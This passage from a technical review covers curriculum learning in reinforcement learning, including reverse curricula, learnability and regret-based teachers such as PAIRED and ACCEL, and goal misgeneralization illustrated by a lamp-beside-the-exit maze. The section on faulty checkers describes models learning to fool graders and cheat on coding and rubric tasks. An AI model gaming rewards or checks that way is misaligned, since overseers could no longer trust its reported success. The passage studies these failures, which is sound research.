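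Du and colleagues warn that after the reverse stage the agent's ability "may still be concentrated around the reference trajectories". On WebShop, eight openings led to an average of 4.08 different situations early in the reverse stage and 2.21 late in it, when all eight led to the same situation 46% of the time. The average rose to 6.68 early in the forward stage and later settled at 4.92.

Fewer distinct situations could mean that the agent had found the best opening, so the count alone does not show a weakness. The success rates provide some further evidence. With ordinary credit assignment, a smaller model reached 68.8% on WebShop after reverse training alone and 74.7% with the forward stage added. Split credit raised this to 80.2%. Practice away from the reference runs probably accounts for some of the 5.9-point gain from the forward stage, although that stage also gave the agent more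 practice from the original start. None of these measurements shows what goal the agent had learned.

### A lamp beside the exit

Narrow experience is dangerous when an agent can always reach the goal by pursuing something else. Suppose a corridor has squares numbered 1 to 15, with the exit at square 10 and a lamp over square 11. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If every start in the curriculum is to the left of the exit, an agent that heads for the lamp steps on the exit on its way and earns full reward every time. So does an agent that heads for square 10 whatever is there. The table gives the reward each rule would earn in some test levels.

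| Test level | Go to the exit | Go to the lamp | Go to square 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 6, as in training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Start at 14 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Start at 6, lamp moved to 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Start at 6, exit moved to 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Start at 6, exit moved to 3 and lamp to 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting the agent beyond the lamp exposes the lamp rule, because the agent stops at square 11 and never reaches the exit. No choice of start can expose the rule "go to square 10". A reverse curriculum changes only the starts, so an agent can still earn full reward by pursuing something that stays in a fixed relation to the goal. Sometimes no start can expose the lamp rule either. In the point maze, Florensa and colleagues counted any position within 30 cm of the target as success, so an agent that went to a lamp 20 cm from the target would have earned full reward from every start in the maze.

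Their algorithm would probably generate the useful starts in the corridor. Random walks from the exit go both ways, so they would reach square 12 in the first few rounds, before the agent had formed a habit. The agent would sometimes reach the exit from there by accident, so the filter would keep the start, with a success rate between 0.1 and 0.9, and training would teach the agent to walk left. But an agent that already stopped at the lamp would never succeed from square 12, and the filter would drop the start that could have corrected it. A demonstration recorded from the left would never include square 12. On this point, starts from random walks look safer than starts from a single demonstration.

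The closest experimental support comes from agents trained with ordinary starts. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) used a T-shaped maze in which a green or purple signal at the start showed which of two exits would give a reward of 1 and which would give −1. The agents could remember the signal, but once they had learned to take a different path for each signal, they could choose the exit from their location alone. When the researchers added ice that pushed the agents from one path to the other, the agents' returns fell sharply. Location had become a proxy for the signal because the agents' own competence narrowed what they experienced. Starts copied from their successful runs would preserve this link, while starts that paired each location with either signal would break it, as long as the agent still knew which signal applied.

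Telling the agent its goal helps only if the agent needs that information to choose the right action. Suppose the agent in the corridor receives the number of the exit square as an input. If the exit is always at 10, the input never changes and the agent can ignore it. If the lamp moves with the exit, the number changes, but the agent can still follow the lamp instead. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) notes that in some goal-conditioned datasets the current state is enough to predict the right action, so a policy can ignore the goal. In others the goal alone is enough, so a policy can ignore the current state.

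The agent needs the number only when training includes levels where the exit and the lamp are in different places. A curriculum that varies the goal can include such levels by accident. If the lamp stays over square 11 while the agent practises reaching squares 9, 7 and 3, going to the lamp soon stops earning reward. A curriculum that varies only the starting square doesn't separate the exit from the lamp in this way.

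Language model agents can also ignore a plainly stated task. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents to answer factual questions with a search tool and mathematics questions with a code interpreter, and attached a particular pair of formatting tags to the factual questions. When a mathematics question later had the same tags, the agent searched the web, although the question called for code. In training, every question with those tags had required a search.

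### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have compared goal misgeneralization under a reverse curriculum and under ordinary starting states. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they compared training on average return with training that minimizes regret.

An experiment in a maze with a lamp just beyond the exit would be enough to settle the question. The maze should be small enough for agents with ordinary starts to learn it too, because an agent that cannot navigate would fail for lack of skill. Three groups of agents would train with the same reward, network and number of steps. One would train from uniform starts, one from starts grown by random walks, and one from starts taken backwards along demonstrations. The researchers would compare agents with equal success on the training levels. They would move the lamp to a dead end and count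 how often each agent went to the exit, to the lamp, or to neither.

Another group should train on the same starts as the random-walk group, but in shuffled order. If both groups followed the lamp equally often, and more often than the agents with uniform starts, the cause would be the choice of starts. If only the group with the original order followed it, the cause would be the order. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with the lamp displaced in 1%, 2% and 10% of the training levels, since 2% was enough to change the result in CoinRun. A reverse curriculum might need a larger or smaller share than ordinary training.

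## Teachers that select by difficulty or progress

A reverse curriculum relies on a rough order of difficulty, since starting points farther from the goal are usually harder. Most collections of tasks have no such order. A designer with thousands of mathematics problems may not know which ones suit a particular model, and the suitable problems change as the model learns. An automatic teacher can identify them from the model's scores.

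### The task with the fastest progress

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, treated the choice of task as a bandit problem, in which a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts must divide the time between trying them all and playing the best one so far. Each machine is a task, and its payout is the student's progress on that task. The teacher's reward is r = x − x′, where x is the student's current score on the task and x′ is its score the last time it practised that task.

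The teacher keeps a running estimate Q of the progress on each task. After the student practises task i, the teacher updates the estimate:

Q<sub>new</sub>(i) = α r + (1 − α) Q<sub>old</sub>(i),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old results fade. With α = 0.1, a rise in score from 0.40 to 0.50 moves an estimate of 0.02 to 0.028. The teacher then usually picks the task with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. In another version, it samples each task with a probability proportional to e<sup>Q/τ</sup>, where a larger τ makes the choice more even.

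A student that moves on to long sums may forget how to do short ones. Matiisen and colleagues therefore had the teacher rank tasks by the absolute value of Q, so that it also returns to a task when the student's score on it falls. This helped almost every version of the teacher they tried.

They first tested the method on supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, training a network to add numbers of up to nine digits. The teacher beat both uniform sampling and the best hand-designed curriculum from earlier research. But when the lengths of the two numbers varied separately, uniform sampling was competitive and the hand-designed curriculum was hard to beat.

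In the second test, an agent in the video game Minecraft had to find a target in a maze of four rooms separated by lava and walls. An agent trained only on this maze made no progress, and one trained on a uniform mix of this maze and four simpler ones progressed slowly. An agent trained on mazes chosen by the teacher did about as well as one trained on a hand-tuned sequence. Each result averages only three runs.

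### Tasks the student solves half the time

Progress is harder to measure than success rate because it takes at least two scores on the same task. Florensa and colleagues used success rate when they kept starts with a rate between 0.1 and 0.9. The learnability score replaces such cut-offs with a smooth curve. If the student succeeds with probability p, the task scores p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5.

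*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) takes the formula p(1 − p) from Tzannetos and colleagues and justifies it in three ways. First, the student has a probability p of succeeding and learning from that success, and its success rate can still rise by 1 − p, so the product is a rough measure of expected improvement. Second, Tzannetos and colleagues had proved that, in two simple settings, picking the task with the highest score gives the largest expected improvement at each step. Third, the formula is the variance of a pass-or-fail result, so it is highest on tasks where the student is least consistent.

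Rutherford and colleagues built a teacher that selects levels by this score. By default, it tests the student on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 updates, half of the training levels come from that set and half are new random ones. The method beat domain randomization in four simulated domains, including grid mazes and robot navigation. It also beat several teachers that try to select by regret but whose estimates mostly tracked the success rate.

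Language model developers have adopted the same idea. In *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) selected reasoning questions this way and reached higher final accuracy, in some cases with a third of the training steps. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation, which similarly gives more weight to questions of intermediate difficulty. In *ACTOR-CURATOR*, Gu, Light and colleagues (2026) calculate that the average size of the result is 2√(p(1 − p)) for a question with success rate p. This is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.6 at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 0 or 1.

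A cruder method is to filter the tasks once, before training. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a set of 21,681 coding tasks from which its developers kept only the 2,699 that a model solved one, two or three times in four attempts. Tasks removed by a filter like this can never be chosen during training, whereas Rutherford and colleagues choose half of their training levels at random, so any level can still appear.

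### The teacher's own objective

All of these teachers maximize a proxy for useful learning. Matiisen and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted the student to succeed on a final task, but it always fails that task at first, so its score gives the teacher no guidance. They instead used the change in score on each practised task. Over a whole run these changes telescope, much as potential-based bonuses do, and add up to the sum of the student's final scores on all the tasks. That sum is a good substitute for the score on the final task if the final task combines the skills of the others, which they assume.

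A poor substitute can waste training on practice that teaches nothing. It can also leave the student better at the tasks the teacher favours and worse at the rest than it would otherwise have been, or it can change the student's goal.

A teacher that selects tasks by learnability can waste training on a task the agent can't get better at. If a hidden coin flip decides the reward whatever the agent does, the agent's success rate p stays at 0.5, and the task always gets the highest learnability score, p(1 − p) = 0.25. The formula treats 1 − p as room for improvement, but no improvement is possible on this task. Measuring p more carefully would only confirm that it is 0.5.

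If a teacher samples in proportion to learnability from this coin-flip task and 99 ordinary ones, it wastes a larger share of practice on the coin flip as the student improves. The coin flip gets 1% of the practice when the student solves every ordinary task half the time, 2.7% when it solves them 90% of the time, and about 20% when it solves them 99% of the time.

A teacher that selects by progress is less vulnerable, since the student's true success rate on the coin flip never changes. But if each score comes from a single episode, the score jumps between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the size of Q then stays around 0.05, as it would if every session raised the score by five percentage points. Averaging each score over many episodes shrinks this false signal toward zero.

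Selecting the wrong tasks may do little harm in practice. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared two difficulty filters for a language model. One removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other removed 27.6%. With five runs each, the resulting models differed by less than one percentage point on new problems, a difference too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

### What a task is worth later

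Even accurately measured progress can mislead a teacher, because it covers only the task the student has just practised. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, give three conditions that together make it optimal to pick the task with the most expected progress of its own. All tasks matter equally, practice on one task has no immediate effect on the others, and it has no effect on what the student can learn later. Without these conditions, the value of practising task m is

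w(m) Δ(m) + Σ<sub>m′≠m</sub> w(m′) Δ(m′) + later gains,

where w is a task's importance and Δ is the expected change in the student's score on it. A teacher that selects by local progress estimates only Δ(m). It would undervalue a dull task that the student must master before it can begin an important one.

Pappalardo and colleagues estimated the missing terms by asking a language model, before training, which tasks would help with which others. They tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game. When only one goal mattered, the agent trained with their teacher placed a furnace in 79% of episodes and reached the dungeon in 44%, compared with 0% and 2% when tasks were selected by progress alone. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. With all the weight on one goal, the simpler teacher had no basis for choosing among the other 255, so it picked mostly at random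 until the agent made progress on the target.

When all the goals mattered equally, the two teachers got similar results with an ordinary agent. With an agent that could use its earlier skills as subroutines, the new teacher averaged 31.3% success and the simpler one 25.5%. The method models only the ways that learning one task helps with another. If an early task taught a habit that hurt the agent later, such as following lamps, neither teacher would lower that task's priority because of it.

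The Actor-Curator method of Gu and colleagues aims at improvement directly. A small language model, the curator, picks problems from a random batch. The main model answers each problem several times and learns from the rewards, and the teacher then estimates how much the update improved performance on each problem. For an answer y, let A(y) be its reward minus the average reward for that problem. The estimate averages

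[π<sub>new</sub>(y) / π<sub>old</sub>(y)] × A(y)

over the answers that the model gave before the update. Suppose the model gave one right and one wrong answer, each with probability 0.5, so that A is 0.5 and −0.5. If the update moves the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the estimate is (1.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.1, which is exactly the rise in the success rate. The curator learns to favour problems with high estimates.

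This estimate reuses the rewards that the update trained on. If a coin toss had decided which of the two answers was marked "right", the calculation would still give an improvement of 0.1. Mathematics questions with fixed answers avoid this problem because the same answer always gets the same mark. That mark could still be wrong, however, and Gu and colleagues say their method needs a reliable reward.

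With a 3-billion-parameter model, Actor-Curator reached 36.4% on a set of pattern puzzles, compared with 27.9% for the next best method. When both methods trained on the same 12,000 mathematics problems, Actor-Curator beat uniform sampling on the hard AIME 2024 competition (30.0% to 23.3%) but lost on the broader MATH500 test (81.0% to 83.0%). This pattern could mean that the teacher shifted the model's skills toward hard problems, but the gaps are only two problems out of 30 and ten out of 500.

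A designer can also choose in advance which skills the teacher should prioritise. In *DeliveryGym*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to work as a courier in simulated cities. After every 200 training runs, they tested it on fixed probes of three skills: obeying traffic lights, avoiding obstacles and juggling several orders. The teacher devoted 70% of the training to these skills, giving more practice in those the agent failed more often, and drew the other 30% from the ordinary mix of shifts. Compared with uniform sampling, this raised the probe scores by 16, 18 and 26 percentage points respectively.

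Those probes also steered the training, so it isn't surprising that their scores rose. Income on a separate set of evaluation shifts is better evidence. It was 18% higher than with uniform sampling after 100 updates, and 10% higher than with a curriculum fixed to the agent's initial weaknesses. Adjusting the curriculum as the agent's weaknesses changed therefore improved its work overall. The researchers chose the three skills from failures they had already seen, and the method would not deliberately give extra practice on a weakness that had no probe.

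### When the checker is wrong

So far the reward has been correct, or at worst random. In much language model training, a program called a checker decides whether an answer is right, and it can be systematically wrong. Suppose a student solves one task 90% of the time and the checker grades it correctly, so the task's learnability is 0.09. The student can't do a second task at all, but a faulty checker marks half of its attempts correct, so that task's learnability is 0.25. A teacher that samples tasks in proportion to learnability would choose the second task almost three times as often as the first.

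Unlike the coin flip, this task teaches the student something. Whatever fools the checker earns the reward, so training reinforces it. A progress-based teacher would also count the rising score as progress. Once the student fools the checker 90% of the time, the learnability score drops to 0.09 and the teacher turns to other tasks, but by then the student has learned how to fool it. This is reward misspecification, and the teacher's choice of tasks determines how often the student is rewarded for exploiting the checker's error.

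Faulty checkers are common enough for this to matter. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 computer tasks in which three leading models were told to cheat and succeeded on 22% of the tasks. Amplification also requires faulty tasks to be more common among the tasks the teacher tends to select, and the evidence on that is mixed.

The closest evidence comes from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which audited a collection of programming tasks called SWE-Gym. Hidden tests decide whether the agent's fix earns a reward. Language models from two families reviewed these tests, and the audit counted an error only if running code confirmed it. In a training set of 512 tasks, the tests rejected some correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that a base model never solved and in 20% of those it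 sometimes solved.

Replacing the never-solved tasks with sometimes-solved ones reduced the flawed share of the set from 28% to 19%. But the model had learned almost nothing from the removed flawed tasks under GRPO, because all its answers to them scored zero. The harmful errors were in the flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved. The filter kept these tasks, and their share of the informative groups of answers barely changed, from 19.5% to 19.9%.

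Those errors cause tests to reject correct work, whereas the thought experiment concerns rewards for wrong work. Zhang and colleagues also found that about a quarter of the distinct patches that passed the tests were wrong, and the share was between 19% and 36% at every success rate. A teacher that prefers tasks with middling success rates would therefore not find many more of these wrong patches than one that picks tasks at random. A smaller study, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), gives more reason for concern. Of the 39 passable tasks in its sample, 35 had tests that would accept a wrong patch, so a filter that keeps only passable tasks would keep mostly exploitable ones.

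A model can learn quite specific things from such tasks. One SWE-Gym task requires a warning about an outdated feature without giving its wording, but the hidden test checks for the exact sentence from the original project. In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the original sentence, and four others failed only because their wording differed. Training therefore favoured recalling the text over fixing the problem.

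Zhang and colleagues then compared models trained on different sets. The filtered set produced the most informative groups and the highest training reward, so a teacher that uses only scores would rank it highest. Yet its models improved on the base model by an average of 0.9 percentage points on two outside benchmarks, compared with 1.4 for the unfiltered set and 3.9 for a set of audited tasks. With three runs per set, the difference between 0.9 and 1.4 means little, but the advantage of auditing is fairly clear. The filter was fixed, though, and an adaptive teacher might behave differently.

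Whether exploitation grows during training is also uncertain. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained small models on 250 coding tasks with either the original weak tests or much more thorough ones. Over 400 steps, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow under the weak tests. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and the two groups ended within a fraction of a point of each other on new tasks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that exploitation did grow when a weak language model was the grader. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria for which the credit was undeserved rose from 39% to 65%.

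An error in the reward can change a model's behaviour. When the checker in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. None of these three studies varied how a teacher selects tasks, so they do not show whether selection makes such changes more likely.

Comparing different models' success rates can help find faulty tasks that a single student's success rate can't reveal. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) recommends discarding problems that a weak model solves more often than a strong one, because their reference answers are often wrong.

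### A settled wrong goal

The experiments on selecting tasks by difficulty and progress support the concern about wasted training and, less firmly, the concern about distorted skills. None of them tested whether agents had learned an unintended goal even though the reward was correct. The scoring formulas suggest when these teachers would correct a proxy goal and when they would not.

Suppose a few of the mazes have the lamp over a dead end instead of the exit. As with the starts beyond the lamp in the corridor, the teacher would add practice on these mazes early on, while the student still finds the exit in some of them. But a student that has learned to go to the lamp might succeed in 95% of the ordinary mazes and 5% of the dead-end ones, and both kinds would then score 0.0475. If it never succeeds in the dead-end mazes, they score zero, the same as a maze with no exit, and a progress-based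 teacher measures no change in them either.

How often the student meets a correction then depends on the rest of the training mix. Rutherford and colleagues draw half of their levels at random, so if 2% of random mazes have a misplaced lamp, at least about 1% of the training levels will too. A filter that drops unsolved tasks would remove all of these mazes. The DeliveryGym teacher gives more practice where the student fails more often, so it would favour them, but only if someone had written a probe for misplaced lamps.

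The learnability score cannot distinguish the two kinds of maze because it treats success rates of 5% and 95% alike. But the best possible success rate is 1 in both, so the student's regret is about 0.95 where the lamp hangs over a dead end and 0.05 where it hangs over the exit.

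## PAIRED and teachers that look for regret

A teacher that ranked mazes by regret would send a lamp-following student straight to the mazes with a misplaced lamp. But to calculate regret, the teacher would need the best return achievable in each maze, which is usually unknown. Such teachers therefore estimate regret, and their success depends heavily on how accurate those estimates are.

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the general problem unsupervised environment design. The designer supplies an environment with some features left open, called free parameters, such as the positions of the walls, start and exit in a maze. The teacher sets these parameters to produce levels and adjusts its choices as the student learns. The designer no longer has to specify a training distribution but still decides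 what the teacher can change. For example, if the lamp's position isn't a free parameter, the teacher will never build a maze with the lamp in the wrong place.

### What the teacher tries to maximize

Suppose a teacher can choose among three mazes.

| Maze | Best achievable return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Already mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Solvable, but the student usually fails | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

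A teacher that minimizes the student's return picks the maze with the walled-off exit, where there is nothing to learn, while one that maximizes regret picks the maze that the student could solve but usually doesn't. Choosing mazes at random puts two-thirds of the training in the other two. The learnability score would also favour the solvable maze here, but only because the student sometimes succeeds in it.

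Dennis and colleagues link these three aims to older rules for making decisions when nobody knows how probable each situation is. Random choice corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. Minimizing return corresponds to Wald's maximin rule, which prepares for the worst outcome. Maximizing regret corresponds to Savage's minimax regret, which looks for the policy π with the smallest value of

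max<sub>θ</sub> [ V<sub>max</sub>(θ) − V(π; θ) ],

where V<sub>max</sub>(θ) is the best return achievable in level θ. This expression doesn't include how often a level appears, so a failure on a rare kind of level counts in full instead of being diluted in an average.

Dennis and colleagues proved that a minimax regret policy succeeds in every level where success is possible, if the task meets three conditions. Every outcome must be either a success or a failure, and some single policy must succeed wherever success is possible. The gap C between the returns of the worst success and the best failure must also be larger than the spread of returns within either group. The policy that succeeds wherever possible then has regret below C in every level, because its outcome is always in the same group as the best achievable one. Any policy that fails in a solvable level has regret of at least C there,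 so it cannot be a minimax regret policy.

The usual maze reward doesn't meet the condition on the gap. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, give the reward for reaching the exit as 1 − 0.9 × T/T<sub>max</sub>, where T is the number of steps taken and T<sub>max</sub> is the time limit. Successes earn between 0.1 and 1 and failures earn 0, so the gap between failure and the slowest success is 0.1, while the spread among successes is 0.9. A policy that is quick in short mazes and gives up in very long ones could have a smaller worst-case regret than one that solves every maze slowly. The condition would hold if every success took less than about 55% of the time limit.

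### Two students and a level builder

The method that Dennis and colleagues proposed is called PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. It trains a second student to estimate the best achievable return. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train, the antagonist is the second student, and the adversary is the teacher, a network that learns to build levels. Training repeats four steps:

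1. The adversary builds a level. In the maze experiments, it places the start, then the exit, then one wall block at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It updates the adversary and the antagonist to increase this estimate, and the protagonist to decrease it.

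If the antagonist scores 0.7, 0 and 0.6 in a maze and the protagonist scores 0.3, 0 and 0, the estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average, or 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The adversary's score is this regret. If it walls off the exit, both agents score 0 and so does the adversary. Quick solutions score higher, so the antagonist scores more in a short maze than in a long one, and the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the adversary must build a harder one.

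Dennis and colleagues found that using the antagonist's best return made the regret estimate less noisy, but luck can also inflate that estimate. In the task where a hidden coin flip decides the reward, no policy can average more than 0.5, so the true regret is zero. If the antagonist plays four times, it wins at least once about 94% of the time, so its best return averages about 0.94. The protagonist averages 0.5, so the estimated regret is about 0.44.

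PAIRED's theoretical guarantee applies at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own policy. Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist then follows a minimax regret policy, provided that the antagonist and the adversary are also making the best joint response to it. Under that condition, the antagonist achieves the best possible return in the chosen level, so the estimated regret equals the true regret, and no other level would give the protagonist higher regret.

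A maze with a locked door shows why the proviso matters. Suppose the exit can be reached only through the door, the key is elsewhere in the maze, and neither agent has learned to use keys. The adversary gains nothing by building such a maze, since both agents would fail. Because no maze then requires a key, the antagonist has no incentive to learn to use one. No player can do better by changing only its own strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium, yet the protagonist has high regret in every locked maze. Without the proviso, the theory guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level.

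Mead and colleagues found much the same problem in practice. They trained agents with PAIRED on mazes that could contain a key and a locked door. The agents then did extremely poorly on test mazes that could be solved only by using the key. The researchers think this happened because the antagonist trains on the same levels as the student, so an obstacle that is new to one is usually new to both.

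In the original experiments, PAIRED agents solved unfamiliar mazes more often than agents trained with the alternatives. Dennis and colleagues tested agents from five training runs, with ten attempts per run. In a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for a teacher that minimized return and 0% for domain randomization. In another, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others never did. These figures are rough, since 18% is only nine successes in 50 attempts.

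They also trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot while a teacher applied forces to its joints. When they stopped limiting those forces, PAIRED kept the task solvable, but the teacher that minimized the robot's return made it impossible, and the return stayed at zero for the rest of training.

PAIRED's advantage over random levels in mazes has not held up well. In experiments by Mead and colleagues, agents trained with domain randomization solved Labyrinth in 51% of attempts, and PAIRED did about as well as domain randomization across all the ordinary test mazes. The details of training probably contributed to the zeros in the 2020 results.

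### Replaying and editing random levels

A teacher can also look for high-regret levels without learning to build them. Prioritized level replay draws levels at random, scores each one by how much the student might still learn from it, and stores the highest-scoring levels. In each episode, the student replays a stored level with some probability and otherwise gets a new random one. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposed a robust version that scores levels by estimated regret and trains the student only on replayed levels. The student plays new random levels only so that the teacher can score them.

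Training on less data might seem wasteful. Jiang and colleagues argue that random levels pull the student toward policies that do well in typical levels at the expense of the worst ones. They proved that if the student also trains on random levels, its largest regret at equilibrium can exceed the smallest possible value by up to

2(B<sub>max</sub> − B<sub>min</sub>)(1 − p),

where B<sub>max</sub> and B<sub>min</sub> are the highest and lowest possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, this allowance is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With p = 0.95, it is 0.1. The robust version removes the allowance entirely.

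It also removes the safeguard of random levels. A maze with a misplaced lamp then affects training only if it scores high enough for the teacher to store, so a poor score can exclude such mazes altogether.

Replay has no antagonist, so it needs another way to estimate regret. Jiang and colleagues used two scores, both based on the critic's predictions of future return. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which results exceeded the critic's predictions, counting any shortfall as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest return the student has achieved in the level and subtracts the critic's average prediction over the steps of the episode.

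After fewer than 250 million training steps, agents trained with either version of replay did better on unfamiliar mazes than PAIRED agents did after 3 billion. The agent trained with the robust version learned something close to the right-hand rule, a way to solve many mazes by always following the wall on one's right.

Random search becomes less efficient as levels get bigger, because useful levels make up a smaller share of the possibilities. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, a method that edits levels that have already proved useful. After the student trains on a stored level, the teacher makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing wall blocks or moving the exit. The student then plays the edited level without training on it, and the teacher stores the level if its estimated regret is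 high. In the maze experiments, the process starts from empty rooms, and the mazes become complex only because edits that raise the estimated regret survive.

ACCEL assumes that a small edit usually changes regret only a little, so slightly edited versions of a useful level are worth trying. Small edits can still require different behaviour. Parker-Holder and colleagues show three mazes derived from the same original that look similar from the start but require the agent to explore in different directions. They suggest that this variety may discourage the agent from memorizing a route.

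On mazes of 51 by 51 squares, much larger than those in training, ACCEL agents succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for robust replay, and the other methods failed. ACCEL also did best at training a simulated two-legged robot to walk over stumps, pits and stairs, reaching nearly 75% of the best possible performance, almost three times as much as the next best method. The robot loses 100 points when it falls, and many random levels were too hard for it to learn anything from. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that agents facing such levels may learn to avoid falling rather than try to move forward. If so, badly chosen levels can lead an agent to learn a safer behavior in place of the intended task, even when doing the task would earn more reward.

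### Exposing an error or exploiting the estimate

A teacher that maximizes regret looks for levels where the student fails but, in principle, only those where it could do better. If a level has positive regret, some policy earns more there than the student does, and if the reward is correct, training on that level pushes the student toward such a policy. A level with a walled-off exit has zero regret because no policy can solve it, so the teacher gains nothing by choosing it. In practice, however, teachers maximize an estimate of regret, and they can raise that estimate in ways that do little to help the student.

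Jiang and colleagues saw this happen in a car-racing simulation. The teacher drew closed tracks by choosing up to 12 control points, and the researchers tested the trained drivers on copies of 20 Formula One tracks. PAIRED's teacher often produced simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist, and the tracks became simpler as training went on. The protagonist ended up driving badly even on easy tracks, and it did worse on the Formula One tracks than a driver trained on random tracks.

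The antagonist's advantage on those tracks was probably real. No antagonist can beat the best policy on average, so the difference between the two agents' average returns never exceeds the true regret. But it can underestimate the true regret by much more in some levels than in others. Suppose the best possible return is 1 on each of two tracks. On the simple track, the antagonist averages 0.9 and the protagonist 0.6, so the estimated regret is 0.3 and the true regret is 0.4. On the hard track, they average 0.3 and 0.2, so the estimated regret is 0.1 and the true regret is 0.8. The teacher would choose the simple track, although the protagonist could improve twice as much on the hard one.

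Adding replay to PAIRED reduced the problem. In this combination, the adversary still proposes tracks, but both drivers train only on stored ones. The protagonist trained this way did significantly better than one trained with PAIRED alone, but worse than one trained on random tracks. Robust replay did best, despite training on only half of the driving data it collected. Jiang and colleagues measured how well the agents drove and did not test for unintended goals, so their results show that exploiting the estimate can damage skill, but not whether it can also change an agent's goal.

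*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) describes two further changes to PAIRED. The first gives the teacher and both students a bonus for varied behaviour. The second, as Mead and colleagues describe it, trains one student to imitate the other. This should make it harder for the teacher to earn reward from an accidental difference between them. With these changes, PAIRED performed about as well as replay methods in car racing, mazes and two-legged walking.

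### What the estimates measure

The scores that replay methods use can fail even when no teacher learns to exploit them. Rutherford and colleagues examined this in a simulated navigation task where a robot senses only the distances to nearby obstacles. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across a trained agent's success rates from 0% to 100%, and compared the scores with those rates. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with success rate, although regret falls as success rises. Positive value loss was weakly related to learnability, but it was so noisy that many mastered levels also scored highly. The teachers therefore used much of the training on levels that the agent could already solve.

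Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic causes the problem. A robot that sees little of its surroundings can't predict its future return accurately, and this error makes both scores inaccurate. Partial views are common in this field, so the problem probably affects more than one simulator.

To test whether regret itself was a poor guide, they tried a teacher with nearly perfect information. It chose only from solvable levels and scored each one 1 − p, where p is the student's success rate. This teacher matched their own method, which selects by learnability, and beat the usual regret-based teachers. When they let it choose from all levels, it performed poorly, because an impossible level has p = 0 and gets the highest score. So regret is a sound aim when the teacher knows which levels are solvable.

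They ran each trained agent on 10,000 random solvable levels and looked separately at the small share where it did worst. The methods had similar average success rates across all the levels and differed only on the worst ones. A proxy goal that fails in rare situations would also be easy to miss in an average.

The same weakness affects the mazes with a misplaced lamp. A student that finds the exit in 5% of its attempts at such a maze has a highest return of 1. If the critic correctly predicts 0.05, maximum Monte Carlo gives a score of 0.95, which equals the true regret. But a critic that has learned to predict success whenever a lamp is present may predict 0.95, which gives a score of 0.05, the same as for an ordinary maze. If the student has never found the exit, its highest return is 0 and the score is zero or negative. Positive value loss doesn't help in that case either, because walking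 into a dead end never turns out better than the critic predicted.

### Repairs to the training and to the estimate

One line of repair deals with the game between teacher and student. The guarantees for PAIRED and robust replay apply only if training reaches an equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that it probably won't when both players are neural networks trained against each other. They replaced the level-building network with a list of probabilities, one for each level in a fixed set. If y<sub>i</sub> is the probability of level i, the teacher maximizes

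Σ<sub>i</sub> y<sub>i</sub> × regret<sub>i</sub> + α H(y),

where H(y) is the entropy of the probabilities, which is larger when they are more even, and α sets how much evenness counts. Without the entropy term, the teacher would put all the weight on the level with the highest regret. With it, the best probabilities are proportional to e<sup>regret/α</sup>, as long as no minimum probability interferes. If α = 0.5, a maze with a regret of 0.95 appears about six times as often as one with a regret of 0.05.

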